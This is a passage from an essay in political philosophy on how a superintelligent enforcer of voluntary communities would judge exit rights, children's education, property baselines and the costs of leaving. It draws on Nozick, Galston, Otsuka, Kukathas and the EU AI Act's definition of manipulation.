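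Baccarini and Perhat also write that Meliha "was misled" about her options, which isn't quite the same as never having heard of them. If the elders told her that nothing lies beyond the mountains, while trading there every spring, they used a lie to keep her from leaving. Even an enforcer with very few powers might object to that. If the elders believe it themselves, nobody has deceived her, but she is just as stuck. An enforcer that looks for wrongdoing would help her only if the elders lied, while one that considers what she knows would help her either way.

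In a second version of the case, Meliha knows about communities she would prefer, but she would probably die on the journey, and her upbringing has taught her few of the skills she would need to live decently among strangers. Baccarini and Perhat expect Kukathas to reply that every choice involves giving something up. An employer who raises a worker's wages gives her more to lose by resigning, and nobody thinks the employer has wronged her. They answer that all of Meliha's prospects outside are miserable, and that her community's deliberate policies or practices made them so. In their view, a free society must tell people where they could go and also help them develop the abilities they need to leave.

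This requires a standard for a decent life, and cultures disagree about that. Baccarini and Perhat borrow a reply from the political theorist Brian Barry, who lists things that people everywhere treat as bad, such as physical pain, loss of liberty and lack of food. When vaccination ended smallpox in India, some critics regretted that the goddess who protected people from it had lost her purpose, but Barry sees nothing peculiarly Western in preferring health to sickness. His list shows that dying on the road is a bad prospect, but it doesn't settle whether a community has failed a woman who could support herself elsewhere only by scrubbing floors.

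### Galston's four conditions

The political theorist William Galston would let communities depart a long way from liberal values so long as their members can leave. The right to leave must be "effective, and not merely formal", as he is quoted in a review of his 2002 book *Liberal Pluralism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The book sets four conditions for this right, which concern knowledge, capacity, psychology and fitness.

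Suppose a traveller tells Meliha about the other communities. She now meets the knowledge condition, which requires her to be aware of alternatives to her own way of life. But she may never have weighed one way of life against another, and the capacity condition requires that she be able to if she ever wants to. Perhaps she can reason well about anything except her community's prophet, whom she is terrified to doubt even in private. She would then fail the psychological condition, which rules out brainwashing and other non-physical coercion. Even if she overcame her terror, she might speak only a dialect that forty households understand, and so fail the fitness condition, which requires that she be able to take part effectively in some other way of life.

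An enforcer could check the first condition with a short questionnaire. The others are matters of degree, and people will disagree about them. Jones repeats an example from the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin about a seventeen-year-old Indian student from Fiji, who faced a coerced marriage that would stop her from finishing high school. She said her plans were ruined and she was tormented. But when a teacher suggested that she didn't have to marry, she answered indignantly that her religion put parents first and that disobeying her parents would kill them. The enforcer could forbid her family to force her. If she then married for their sake anyway, the enforcer would have to decide whether she was a loyal daughter making a painful choice or a girl whose upbringing had left her unable to refuse.

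When Bolagnos, Dumitru and colleagues (2006) questioned Galston in *À propos de The Practice of Liberal Pluralism de William Galston*, one of them, the philosopher Daniel Weinstock, objected that the state would have to intervene massively in education to satisfy Galston's conditions. Weinstock suspected that Galston was closer than he admitted to liberals who want the state to promote autonomy.

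Galston replied that he meant only two minimum criteria. Anyone who wishes to leave must be able to in practice, and education and culture must not "eradicate any meaningful capacity to choose". He thinks autonomy requires much more, including highly developed powers of rational reflection and a readiness to criticise one's own community. His standard is low, since very few people lose all capacity to choose, but it depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful". The student from Fiji could certainly have said no, but some people would still doubt that her capacity to do so was meaningful.

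The political theorist George Crowder openly asks for more. According to Jones, he thinks real freedom to leave involves the ability to assess a group's norms critically, and he wants schools to teach it. Crowder adopts the philosopher Harry Brighouse's distinction between promoting autonomy, which means urging pupils to live by it, and facilitating it, which means giving them a skill they may use or ignore, much like a foreign language. Jones doubts that teachers could maintain this distinction in a classroom, and notes that Brighouse himself admits the two may be hard to tell apart in practice. The comparison with languages is also misleading, because a girl can stop speaking French when she gets home but may find it hard to stop asking for evidence, for example when her grandmother prays.

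### Yoder and the open future

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick admits that children present especially difficult problems, and he describes one conflict without resolving it. Somebody must somehow make sure that children learn the range of alternatives in the world, but their community may think it important that they not find out about another community, a hundred miles away, where people enjoy great sexual freedom.

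The United States Supreme Court had dealt with a version of it two years earlier, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until age sixteen. Three Amish fathers took their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, out of school after the eighth grade because they believed high school would expose them to worldly values and endanger their salvation. A court fined each father five dollars.

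The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that one or two more years of school would do little for children preparing for life in an Amish community, where they would learn farming and housework by doing them. He also saw no evidence that those who later left would become burdens on society, since they were practical and hard-working. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but noted that some Amish children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and that the state had a legitimate interest in preparing them for such careers.

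Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted. The third, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she shared her father's religious objection to high school. Douglas wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and that a parent who ended her schooling could shut her out of such lives for good. Burger answered that the state had prosecuted the parents, not the children, so the children's wishes weren't at issue.

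Burger and Douglas could agree on every fact about the Amish and still disagree about Galston's fitness condition. Eight grades of school and a knowledge of dairy farming may be an adequate education if a child who leaves the community only has to be able to support herself, but not if she has to be able to become an oceanographer.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed the case in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). He argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she is old enough to use them, and that they can violate those rights in advance. A six-year-old can't marry, for example, but parents who bound her to a future husband would already be infringing a right she will have at twenty. Feinberg thought education should send a child into adulthood with as many open opportunities as possible.

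This principle explains what is wrong with keeping Meliha ignorant, but it is hard to apply beyond extreme cases because pursuing some opportunities rules out others. A boy who spends his childhood on scripture will probably never play professional tennis, but spending it on the tennis court instead would keep him from knowing scripture as his cousins do. Exposure to many ways of life also prevents a child from becoming somebody who has never seriously imagined living differently. A secular parent may consider this no loss, while an Amish parent may consider it the greatest loss of all. A superintelligence could estimate how many careers each upbringing left open, but it couldn't maximise a child's opportunities without deciding which of them mattered.

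Mazie (2005), in *Consenting Adults?*, describes rumspringa, a period beginning at sixteen when the Amish church releases young people from its rules for a year or more. They may try cars, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to be baptised. Mazie asks whether this is a meaningful chance to leave. It teaches them something about the outside world, but parties teach them more about drinking than about education or careers such as nursing.

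He concludes that liberals who favour toleration vastly underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires, and that those who favour autonomy don't appreciate how much intervention it would take to provide one. He therefore considers exit a deeply flawed test of whether a liberal state should accommodate a minority. A state could use other tests, but a framework of voluntary communities relies on exit to justify almost everything it permits.

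### The case for parents

Parents and congregations have their own reasons to resist an official teacher. In *Freedom of Conscience* (2004), Galston discusses the children of Jehovah's Witnesses in Minersville, Pennsylvania, whose school required them to salute the American flag, which their faith treated as idolatry. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1940, but reversed itself in a similar case three years later.

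Galston defends the reversal by appealing to expressive liberty, a presumption that people may live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning. He doesn't think parents should always win, but he wants a state that interferes with conscience to show that it is preventing a real threat, that the threat is causally linked to the policy, and that its remedy does the least possible damage. He also considers it worse to make people profess what they disbelieve than to forbid what their faith requires.

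A compulsory class on other communities might pass these tests if children only had to listen, but it would be harder to defend if they had to sit an exam. To pass, a girl might have to write that the earth is more than four billion years old. Her answer would show what she knows, but her parents may also see it as denying scripture.

Galston's sympathy for parents is hard to reconcile with his knowledge condition. In the discussion that Bolagnos and colleagues published, the philosopher Geneviève Rousselière notes that Galston sided with fundamentalist parents who objected to school textbooks on religious grounds. Wanting children to be aware of alternatives is consistent with letting their parents refuse the books only if a fairly slight awareness is enough.

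Strong parental authority might even serve freedom. Law & Liberty introduces a book by the political theorist Rita Koganzon on why Locke and Rousseau, who opposed absolute rule over adults, preserved authority over children within the family to protect adults' liberty. If parents had less influence over children, fashion, other children and whoever ran the schools would have more. The argument is stronger if the alternative teacher is a superintelligence, because one teacher for everybody could make the same mistake in every home. Parents make different mistakes, so a child who grows up with her father's errors may marry someone whose father was wrong about other things. But parents are also the people most likely to keep a child from learning that she can leave her community.

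Some proposals for preparing people to leave are more modest. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* proposes that schools only make sure pupils have a reasonable ability to leave when membership becomes too painful, without having to turn them into rational choosers of their beliefs. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* would direct policy at adults rather than children and add "entrance paths" into general society to a narrow right of exit. An enforcer could follow this advice by teaching a trade and a common language to anyone over eighteen who asked. That would suit the second Meliha and leave parents mostly alone, but the first Meliha wouldn't know that she could ask.

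### Who writes UniGov's syllabus

Alexander's Archipelago contains the same conflict, because an island may refuse outside media but must let UniGov teach a class to every child. On an island that has given up television, for example, a UniGov representative still tells nine-year-olds that television exists.

An island can't preserve the ignorance its adults chose if its children have to be informed, because the children will tell their parents what they learn in class. The two rules therefore conflict even if the first protects only adults, who chose their island, and the second protects only children, who didn't.

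In the text on Slate Star Codex Abridged, the class gives children directions to the nearest UniGov representative and a list of communities. The list always begins with the capital, which UniGov rules and people consider an inoffensive, neutral option. It always ends with a reminder that UniGov will supply a ship to anyone who gathers enough support for a new community. Alexander doesn't specify who writes the rest of the syllabus. If UniGov does, every child in the Archipelago will hear about UniGov's own city first. Some voters choose the first name on a ballot, and some fifteen-year-olds may choose the first community on the list for the same reason.

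A cautious curriculum writer could limit the class to the islands' names, the ferry times and the embassy's address. Almost nobody could call these facts biased, and they would have been enough to tell Meliha that she could go. But Alexander promises a non-brainwashed view of the world, which must include more than this. A preacher may warn that people who leave go to hell. If the representative contradicts the warning, UniGov is again ruling on the afterlife. If she says nothing, some children will know how to leave but never dare to.

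Describing the other islands is no easier. The representative could report incomes, suicide rates, or how often grown children visit their parents. Even if all the figures were accurate, rich islands would look best on income and close-knit ones on family visits. A committee with a member from every island might agree on the class's timetable but on little of its content. The more the class teaches children about how to judge their communities, the fewer communities will accept it as neutral.

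Alexander imagines that the islanders are proud of the Archipelago and that Christians don't see UniGov as an atheist conglomerate out to steal their children. This goodwill would make the syllabus much easier to write, but it might not last if half of a congregation's teenagers opted out in the same year.

### Knowledge that nobody can give up

Hope and Ludlow (2025), in *Farewell to Westphalia*, propose replacing nation states with communities that govern themselves through blockchains, shared digital records that no single party controls. They think people can voluntarily give up many rights. A Puritan community might renounce music, much as Geneva banned instruments and singing in harmony during the Reformation. But Hope and Ludlow wonder how people who have never heard music could fully understand what they had given up. They conclude that nobody can give up access to knowledge of other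 communities, because the right to leave would mean little without it. Even a voluntary slave would keep the right to a basic education and to virtual visits to other communities.

They accept that such knowledge can threaten a community, but they don't think the threat is fatal. Hasidic Jews, Mormons, Quakers and Mennonites have all survived among neighbours who live very differently. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out the communities that dissolved after contact with their neighbours.

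Hope and Ludlow disagree with Alexander about the syllabus. They argue that no fair and balanced picture of the outside world exists, and that no neutral authority could dictate one if it did. They would therefore let a community describe outsiders as defective or even depraved, provided it lets its members look for themselves. Suppose a girl hears every week that people on other islands are wicked. She could check this on a screen in the library, but is too frightened to try. By Hope and Ludlow's standard, her community has respected her right to knowledge, but UniGov might decide that it had brainwashed her.

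Access to information would also do little for Meliha unless she knew there was something to look up. A basic education might tell her, but someone would have to decide what that education covers, too.

Hope and Ludlow raise a harder case, in which somebody willingly takes a pill that makes her resist learning about other ways of life. Complete freedom seems to include the freedom to be ignorant, but the pill would bind her to a decision by her past self. They suggest that people should always have the means to undo their past choices, even if this does the community some harm, though they don't claim to have solved the problem. The same problem arises without a pill when a nun asks not to receive letters from outside. If an enforcer delivered them anyway, it would keep her informed about the alternatives but disturb the life she had chosen with full knowledge of them.

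### An AI as teacher

An AI could give every child a patient tutor that spoke her dialect and could answer questions about any island. It would know her much better than a visiting representative could, which would help it both to explain things to her and to change her mind.

Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. Donating is a much smaller step than leaving one's family, so the result doesn't show that an AI could persuade a believer to leave her island. But an AI tutor would have years to persuade its pupils, who would be children.

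An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), helps explain where this power comes from. In three experiments, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with a total of 76,977 people. Training models to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructing them in how to persuade made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both methods worked largely by getting the models to supply more information. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that both methods made the models less accurate.

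An enforcer could correct the loss of accuracy by requiring its tutors to tell the truth. The role of information in persuasion is more troubling, because telling a tutor only to inform won't keep it from persuading.

Suppose an AI tutor has prepared two lessons, containing the same true statements, for a fifteen-year-old who is wondering whether to leave her community. The first begins with the university on the next island and ends with the loneliness that many people feel after leaving. The second reverses the order. The tutor predicts that she will stay after the first lesson and leave after the second. A human teacher could choose either lesson without knowing what difference it would make, but the tutor knows, so its choice of lesson is also a choice about where she will live.

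It could toss a coin, but that would leave the decision to chance. It could say nothing until she asked, but that would favour communities that teach their children not to ask. It might do better to let her community appoint an equally capable second tutor to argue for staying, so that she hears both sides. The enforcer would still have to decide how long each tutor could speak, and whether a community that objects to any debate about its faith must take part in one.

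The tutor could also aim for what she would choose after long and careful thought. Some people would reach a different conclusion after a year in a library than after a year of prayer, so the enforcer would have to decide which counts as careful thought.

It is fair to object that this holds AI to an impossible standard, since her parents have steered her since birth and nobody asks them to be neutral. If the tutor stayed silent to avoid influencing her, her parents' influence would prevail. But her parents can't predict her response to every sentence, and they influence a handful of children rather than all of them.

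### A legal definition of manipulation

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes legitimate influence from manipulation. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if three conditions hold. The system must aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. It must thereby cause her to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. And this must cause significant harm to her or to others, or be reasonably likely to.

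Some of this is a matter of fact, and a superintelligence could estimate what the fifteen-year-old would have decided without the tutor. But any good lesson may also lead someone to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, so the rest of the definition has to separate good lessons from bad ones. It does so with words such as "manipulative", "distort", "appreciably", "informed" and "significant harm".

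Calling her behaviour distorted requires a view of how she would behave without the distortion. The standard could be, for example, what she would do if she had heard only her parents, or if she had heard everyone. Whether she has been harmed is just as contentious. If she leaves her church and becomes a happy oceanographer, her teachers may see no harm at all, while her father believes that she has lost her soul. The Act also counts harm to groups, so he could add that his congregation will die out if its children leave.

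An explanatory passage in the Act protects lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment, and "common and legitimate" commercial practices such as advertising, evidently because a broad ban could otherwise cover them. These exceptions are sensible, but an official can't apply them without knowing which practices are legitimate. The Act separately bans AI systems from exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Every pupil of a children's tutor is vulnerable because of her age, so the enforcer would also need to distinguish exploiting a child's trust from relying on it to teach her.

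The law is still useful, because courts can recognise a chatbot that frightens a lonely pensioner into emptying her bank account, just as they can recognise a car in Hart's park. But an enforcer couldn't use its definition to settle what information is adequate, because the definition relies on the idea of an informed decision. If the girl leaves and her father complains that the tutor manipulated her, the enforcer has to know what she needed to understand for her choice to be informed. It has to know the same thing if she stays and complains ten years later that her father never told her enough.

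## Baseline entitlements to resources

Suppose an eighteen-year-old arrives on a new island with almost no possessions. She knows all about the other islands, and nobody has threatened or misled her. Every house and field on the island belongs to somebody, and the same is true of the next island. If all the owners may turn her away, she is free to leave home but has nowhere to stay. If somebody has to take her in or pay for her room, she must have a claim on things that other people regard as theirs. To judge whether the owners have wronged her, the enforcer needs a baseline, meaning a view of what she would have if everyone had treated her fairly.

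### Whose assets?

The enforcer would need a theory of property even if nobody ever left their community. Nozick wrote that a central authority would stop some communities from "invading and seizing others, their persons or assets". Bader points out that Nozick doesn't say how to understand assets. Nozick meant his argument about utopia to stand without his theory of rights, so no clear account of property follows from it.

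Suppose farmers fence off a valley where herders from another community have grazed cattle every autumn for generations. The herders cut the fence. The farmers report an invasion, and the herders reply that the farmers invaded first. The enforcer should send the herders away if the valley belongs to whoever first cultivated it, but if it belongs to whoever first used it, sending them away would help the farmers steal it.

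The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick never spelled out the minimal state's rules of property, which makes them hard to borrow. He thought a holding was just if its owner had justly acquired it from nature, justly received it from somebody else, or justly recovered it after a wrong. He called the principle behind each of these a "complicated truth" and didn't try to formulate it. Instead he relied on his readers' intuitions, and joked about whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the ocean comes to own the ocean. The farmers and the herders would presumably have the same intuition about the ocean but different intuitions about grazing.

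Tracing the valley's history might not settle the matter either. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, observes that people create nothing out of nothing, so every piece of private property either was once unowned or came from something that was. He asks why the first person to take it wasn't stealing what everybody should have held in common. The later history of almost all existing holdings also includes plunder, fraud or enslavement. Nozick thought that correcting these wrongs might require approximate payments from groups that had probably gained to groups that had probably lost.

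The encyclopedia suggests that perhaps we should let past injustices stand where we know too little to correct them. A superintelligence could find out much more about who took what from whom, so it would have less excuse for leaving them uncorrected. It would still have to decide whether a theft two hundred years ago gives anyone a claim today, and it might find that very few islands have owners with a clean title.

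### First claims and the proviso

Under the first baseline, land belongs to whoever claims it first, and then to anyone who receives it by gift or trade. The English philosopher John Locke added that a claimant must leave "enough, and as good" for others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick adopts a weak version of this condition, which he calls the Lockean proviso. A claim fails if it worsens the position of people who are no longer free to use the thing, unless the claimant compensates them.

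Nozick never carefully specifies the baseline for judging whether private ownership leaves a person worse off. On the encyclopedia's reading, the baseline is the life she would have had if all natural resources had remained common to everyone. She therefore has no complaint just because no land is left for her to claim, as long as jobs, cheap bread and the other benefits of private ownership make up for it.

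The proviso protects people in emergencies. Nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for a drink. The same limit applies to an owner whose water hole is the only one left after the others dry up, though Nozick thinks the case would be different if the owner's precautions had saved it. The owner of the only island in an area also may not order a castaway off it as a trespasser.

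The girl on the dock is in a similar position if every island refuses her. Nozick says that owners can violate the proviso even when they act independently, so their refusals together might leave her worse off than if the islands had no owners. He doesn't say which of them would then have to take her in. If one island offers her a bunk and a job gutting fish, she probably has no complaint, because she will live better than somebody foraging on an unowned shore. Nozick accepts that, with a baseline this low, violations arise only in catastrophes or on desert islands.

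The blog post *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) finds Nozick's proviso hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. Nozick refuses to judge property by the distribution of welfare that results, and he doesn't claim that his reforms would make everyone better off than they are now. Yet his proviso requires that claims to property not worsen anyone's position.

He anticipates part of this objection with the case of a medical researcher who makes a cure from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. Sick people who can't afford it are no worse off than if he had never made it, and they could have bought the same chemicals. The proviso therefore restricts only the harm of depriving people of something they would otherwise have had. This fairly answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't justify using a world without private land as the comparison. If the new framework abolished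 a widow's state pension, she could not complain under the proviso as long as she still lived better than a forager.

The rule also strongly favors whoever arrives first. Suppose that Ann and Ben can each get one meal a day by foraging on an unowned coast, and that with a fence and some planning the same coast would yield ten in total. Ann fences it first, hires Ben, gives him two meals a day for his work and keeps eight. Ben eats better than before, so he has no complaint under the proviso. But he could have built the same fence, and he might now have the eight meals if he had started before Ann.

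Michael Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, follows Cohen in making this objection, arguing that Nozick's principle allows a "first grabber" to monopolise every opportunity to improve one's life by acquiring land. If Ann deserves a reward for her work and her idea, that would justify paying her for the fence and the planning, but it is harder to see why it should entitle her to the coast.

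### An equal share for everyone

Otsuka makes Locke's condition far more demanding. He holds that people may claim unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. The review *Libertarianism without Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that he bases his egalitarianism entirely on this condition, the Lockean proviso, from which Nozick derives almost no equality.

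Otsuka is a left-libertarian, which means he combines strong rights over oneself with equal rights to the natural world. He considers shares equally advantageous if they let people reach the same level of welfare. He wants to equalise opportunities, so somebody who relaxes on the beach for a year has no claim on the savings of an equally fortunate neighbour who worked.

People who can't work may need larger or more valuable shares. Otsuka imagines an island where disabled people own the whole beach and able-bodied people own the farmland. The farmers trade food for access to the beach, so everyone can live equally well and nobody is forced to help.

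Otsuka needs this equality to answer an objection to Locke, who thought that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. David Hume replied that a poor man who speaks no foreign language is no freer to leave his country than a man carried aboard a ship asleep is to leave it by jumping into the ocean. In Otsuka's scheme, the poor man could acquire land outside any society and declare it a state with one citizen, or secede if no suitable ungoverned land was left.

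Otsuka concedes that for many people no amount of land would make living alone nearly as good as living in a society. Staying in a society shows their consent only if they also have a wide range of societies to choose from and enough resources to move to one and flourish there. Bertram (2004), in *Libertarianism without inequality (6)*, quotes Otsuka's description of an imagined archipelago with a "superfluity of highly habitable islands" and quick, inexpensive travel. Anybody there who doesn't want to join a society can have an unsettled island.

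Given this equal share, Otsuka takes a very permissive view of what communities may do to adults, and accepts some communities that most liberals would reject. According to Bertram, these could include a copy of the court at Versailles whose members had drawn lots to decide who would be a duke and who a peasant. Bertram objects that people who make such a choice when young may later regret it, and that no state may override certain basic interests, such as religious freedom, whatever its members agreed to.

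Baccarini and Perhat prefer Otsuka's archipelago to Kukathas's but consider it unstable. Otsuka requires even theocracies to educate young people so that they can choose between societies and leave without endangering their well-being. He admits that this could threaten some communities' survival. Baccarini and Perhat infer that the leaders of those communities will refuse, probably out of loyalty to their faith, and ask who may then intervene. The young people have no protection if nobody may, but if a central authority may, Baccarini and Perhat can't see how the archipelago differs from a liberal state that allows its associations to vary widely. They also doubt that places such as Europe and America have enough empty land for new societies.

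A superintelligent enforcer would solve the first half of this problem, because no theocracy could refuse its orders. It would then be a central authority with a single standard of fairness, much like the court in Kukathas's Union of Liberty. But Baccarini and Perhat overstate the second half. A liberal state would forbid an inquisition even among adults who had agreed to one, whereas Otsuka's enforcer could permit it if they all had fair shares and knew what they were agreeing to.

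The enforcer would also have to decide what makes shares equally advantageous. Suppose a runner and a paralysed man own identical plots. Otsuka mentions a weaker test, once proposed by the philosopher Hillel Steiner, on which shares are equal if nobody would prefer another person's. The two plots pass that test but fail Otsuka's, because the paralysed man needs more resources to live equally well. To apply Otsuka's test, the enforcer would have to compare how well different people's lives could go. Most people would gladly give the paralysed man more. They might be less willing to give more to a gloomy man who needs a lake to be as happy as his cheerful neighbour is with a pond.

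### A ticket, a ship and a city

Alexander gives people who leave a community somewhere to go, but not a share of the world's resources. In the text on Slate Star Codex Abridged, UniGov's capital is officially committed to admitting anyone who wants to live there, even people every other community rejects. The girl on the dock could use her free ticket to reach the capital. She could also have a ship if she found enough friends to sustain a colony.

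UniGov could do this without comparing people's welfare or pricing their land. It would also provide more help than the minimal state, which might be an advantage. Bader thinks a more than minimal state might be needed to make moving cheaper.

However, Alexander doesn't say how well people would live in the capital, which might offer the girl a comfortable flat or a bunk in a dormitory for two hundred. This would matter to other communities too, because a harsh island would lose many more members if the capital offered comfortable flats than if it offered dormitories. UniGov's choice of housing would therefore influence which communities survived. UniGov would also have to decide what to give loners, who can't gather enough people for a colony and so don't get a ship, though Otsuka would let each of them have land.

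This baseline's greatest weakness is that it depends on unsettled land, and Alexander admits that our world has no vast frontier. Once people have claimed the last island, a ship is of little use and the capital has to take everyone whom nobody else wants. It will become more crowded unless it expands onto land that other communities regard as their own.

While discussing communities that separate by race, Alexander also suggests taxing wealthier communities to help poorer ones and paying reparations to a black community that starts with less. He doesn't include either in his list of UniGov's tasks. If UniGov took them on, it would have to decide what each community should have had in the first place, a question that tickets and ships seemed to avoid.

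### No entitlement at all

Kukathas's view would entitle the girl to none of this. As Baccarini and Perhat read him, he would only stop her community from holding her by force, so nobody would have to give her a ticket, a room or a field. An island might still welcome her because it needs a nurse or because its members are kind.

This baseline would suit people who distrust central power, since a fund for leavers would be one more power that strong groups could capture. The islanders could also say that they did nothing to make the girl poor, so she should ask her parents for help.

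But an enforcer that gives her nothing still needs a theory of property if it removes her from other people's land. In both societies Kukathas imagined in *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*, people own the unused resources they are first to transform. An enforcer that protected these holdings and recognised no other claims would uphold first claims without even Nozick's proviso, so an owner could order a castaway back into the sea. To avoid taking any view about property, it would have to ignore trespass. The girl could then sleep in any empty house, and the herders and farmers would fight over the valley.

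### A hundred units and two communities

People who agree on equal shares can still disagree about whether to divide resources between communities or between individuals. Suppose an archipelago has 100 units of land and two communities, one with 90 members and the other with 10. If each community gets half the land, members of the larger one have about 0.56 units each, while members of the smaller one have 5. If the land is divided equally between individuals, each person has 1 unit.

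Dividing by community has a precedent, since countries don't normally hand over territory when a neighbour's population grows. But dividing this way would reward people for splitting up. If the ten became ten communities of one, there would be eleven communities with about 9.1 units each, leaving each of the ninety with only about 0.1. The enforcer would therefore need a rule about what counts as a community. The ten would also have a reason to turn newcomers away, because an eleventh member would reduce their shares from 5 units to about 4.5, whereas if shares belonged to individuals, she would bring her own unit.

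Suppose the smaller community has large families and grows to 90 people, while the larger one stays the same size. The result depends on whether the enforcer divides the land again. The table shows the units per person in each community, with the larger one first.

| How the enforcer divides the land | Before the growth | After the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Equally between communities | 0.56 and 5 | 0.56 and 0.56 |
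| Equally between people, and again whenever numbers change | 1 and 1 | 0.56 and 0.56 |
| Equally between the founders, and never again | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.11 |

The first two rules now give the same result, but they handle population growth differently. If the enforcer divides by community, the growing community has to support its new members from its existing share. If the enforcer keeps dividing equally between people, the larger community has to give up 40 of its 90 units, although its own population hasn't changed. Its members might reasonably complain that they had small families so that their children would have enough land, and are now losing land because of other people's choices.

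The third rule protects them, but a child born into the growing community gets only a ninth as much land as a child across the water, and she didn't choose how many siblings she has. Otsuka's principle seems to support her, because under it she should have the same opportunity to live well as anyone else. He also argues that his principle would make bequests impossible, so the families across the water couldn't defend their land as an inheritance.

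The ten founders have only 10 units between them, so they could not give a full unit to each of the 80 additional people. This rules out taking the children's shares from their parents, which might seem fairest because neither the neighbours nor the children would lose out. The enforcer would have to limit births, make the neighbours contribute, or let the children have less. A community that regards children as a gift from God might find a limit on births worse than poverty, while its neighbours might see unlimited births as a slow way of taking their land.

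### Would abundance end the dispute?

An AI that could make everybody rich would make some of these problems much easier. Nobody would fight over grain if there were more than anyone could eat, and UniGov could afford comfortable flats for everyone who came to the capital. Suppose the 100 units stood for all useful resources and an AI increased them to 100,000. Even under the rule least favorable to the growing community, each of its members would have about 111 units, which is more than the whole archipelago had at the start.

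Their neighbours would have 1,000 each. Nobody would have a complaint by Nozick's standard, because everyone would live far better than a forager. The children would still have one by Otsuka's standard, because they would have much less opportunity than their neighbours. Abundance would make the choice between the two baselines less urgent for people who mainly want to prevent poverty, but not for people who care about equality itself.

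Nozick's example of a medical researcher suggests how he might treat the owner of such an AI. If she built it from materials that anyone could have bought, she took nothing from other people, so she could sell its products on her own terms. But Nozick adds that a patent should last roughly as long as it would have taken someone else to make the invention independently. If her rivals were six months behind, her exclusive rights might therefore last only six months. An egalitarian would also ask who owned the land and energy she used.

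Some resources would stay scarce no matter how capable the AI was. Two faiths may regard the same hill as holy, and a perfect copy of it wouldn't satisfy either. Only so much sunlight reaches the Earth. Computers need energy and somewhere to release their heat, so individual utopias like those in Roko's proposal would compete for both. A community living in simulations might have no use for a wide plain that a farming community valued, and the two could trade. But if both wanted the plain, one for wheat and the other for solar panels, the enforcer would again need to know who owned it.

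One solution would be to charge people for what they claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that left-libertarianism can require those who claim rights over natural resources to pay others for the value of those rights. The enforcer could auction the plain and divide the proceeds equally, without judging whether wheat matters more than electricity. An auction would work less well for the holy hill, because a poor congregation might lose it to a rich one that cared about it less.

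Claims on space would raise the first-grabber problem again on a far larger scale. Suppose one community builds the first fast spacecraft and claims every asteroid its probes reach. Nozick discusses somebody who finds a useful substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first the finder makes nobody worse off, because nobody else would have found it. The likelihood that others would have found it grows over time, and Nozick suggests that the finder's rights might then be limited, for example by restricting bequests.

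A superintelligence might be able to estimate when the other communities would have reached the asteroids, and end the first community's exclusive rights at that point. Otsuka's rule would instead require the first community to leave equally good opportunities from the beginning. If the others would have needed a thousand years to get there, the two rules would give very different results for that whole time.

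Population growth could also use up the new wealth quickly if communities could create digital minds. Suppose the enforcer counts these minds as people, and the community of ten doubles every year while the community of ninety stays the same size. After fourteen years there would be almost 164,000 people. An equal share of the 100,000 units would then be about 0.61 units, less than each person had before the AI made them rich.

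The enforcer could protect the ninety by refusing to divide the resources again, but the new minds would then have to live on whatever their creators could spare. It could restrict copying, which a digital community might find as intrusive as a religious one would find a limit on births. Or it could declare that copies aren't people and have no claim to a share, even if they could think and suffer as their creators do.

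## Acceptable costs of leaving

Someone with a fair share of resources may still stay in a community she dislikes because moving would cost too much. Suppose a carpenter would pay 5,000 to live in the next town, but the move would cost her 8,000, so she stays. If a new ferry cuts the cost to 3,000, she leaves, although she likes each town as much as before. Bader therefore counts a community's stability in its favour only where moving costs nothing.

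A superintelligence might be able to predict who would leave if moving were free, but it would need to know which losses count as costs of moving. The ferry fare clearly counts, but the carpenter's friends are harder to classify. Losing them is a cost of moving, but having them nearby may also be why she prefers her town. The enforcer may find few unhappy members if it counts only those who would leave on a free ferry, but it will find many more if it counts everyone who would leave if they could take their friends, mothers and church with them.

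### Two employers

Kukathas would reply that every choice has a cost, and that a person is free to leave as long as nobody physically restrains her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* points out that, on this view, a wife who is psychologically tormented by her husband, extremely poor, and terrified of the world outside is free to leave him.

An employer who raises a worker's wages gives her more to lose by resigning but does her no wrong, so a high cost of leaving can't by itself show that anyone has mistreated a member. Members of a congregation that visits its sick and feeds its widows also have a lot to lose by leaving, and an enforcer would be foolish to punish the congregation for that.

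But suppose a second employer withholds 1,000 of his worker's pay each month and keeps it all if she resigns. After ten years, resigning would cost her 120,000. She would lose money for work she has already done, whereas the first worker could have saved her extra pay and taken it with her. Both employers have made resigning more expensive, the first by treating his worker well and the second by keeping money his worker seems to have earned.

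Kukathas could answer that the second worker agreed to these terms. If the money was never hers, her employer is only refusing to give her a gift. To tell the two employers apart, the enforcer must therefore decide what people are entitled to take with them, as well as calculate how much they lose.

### Barry's three kinds of cost

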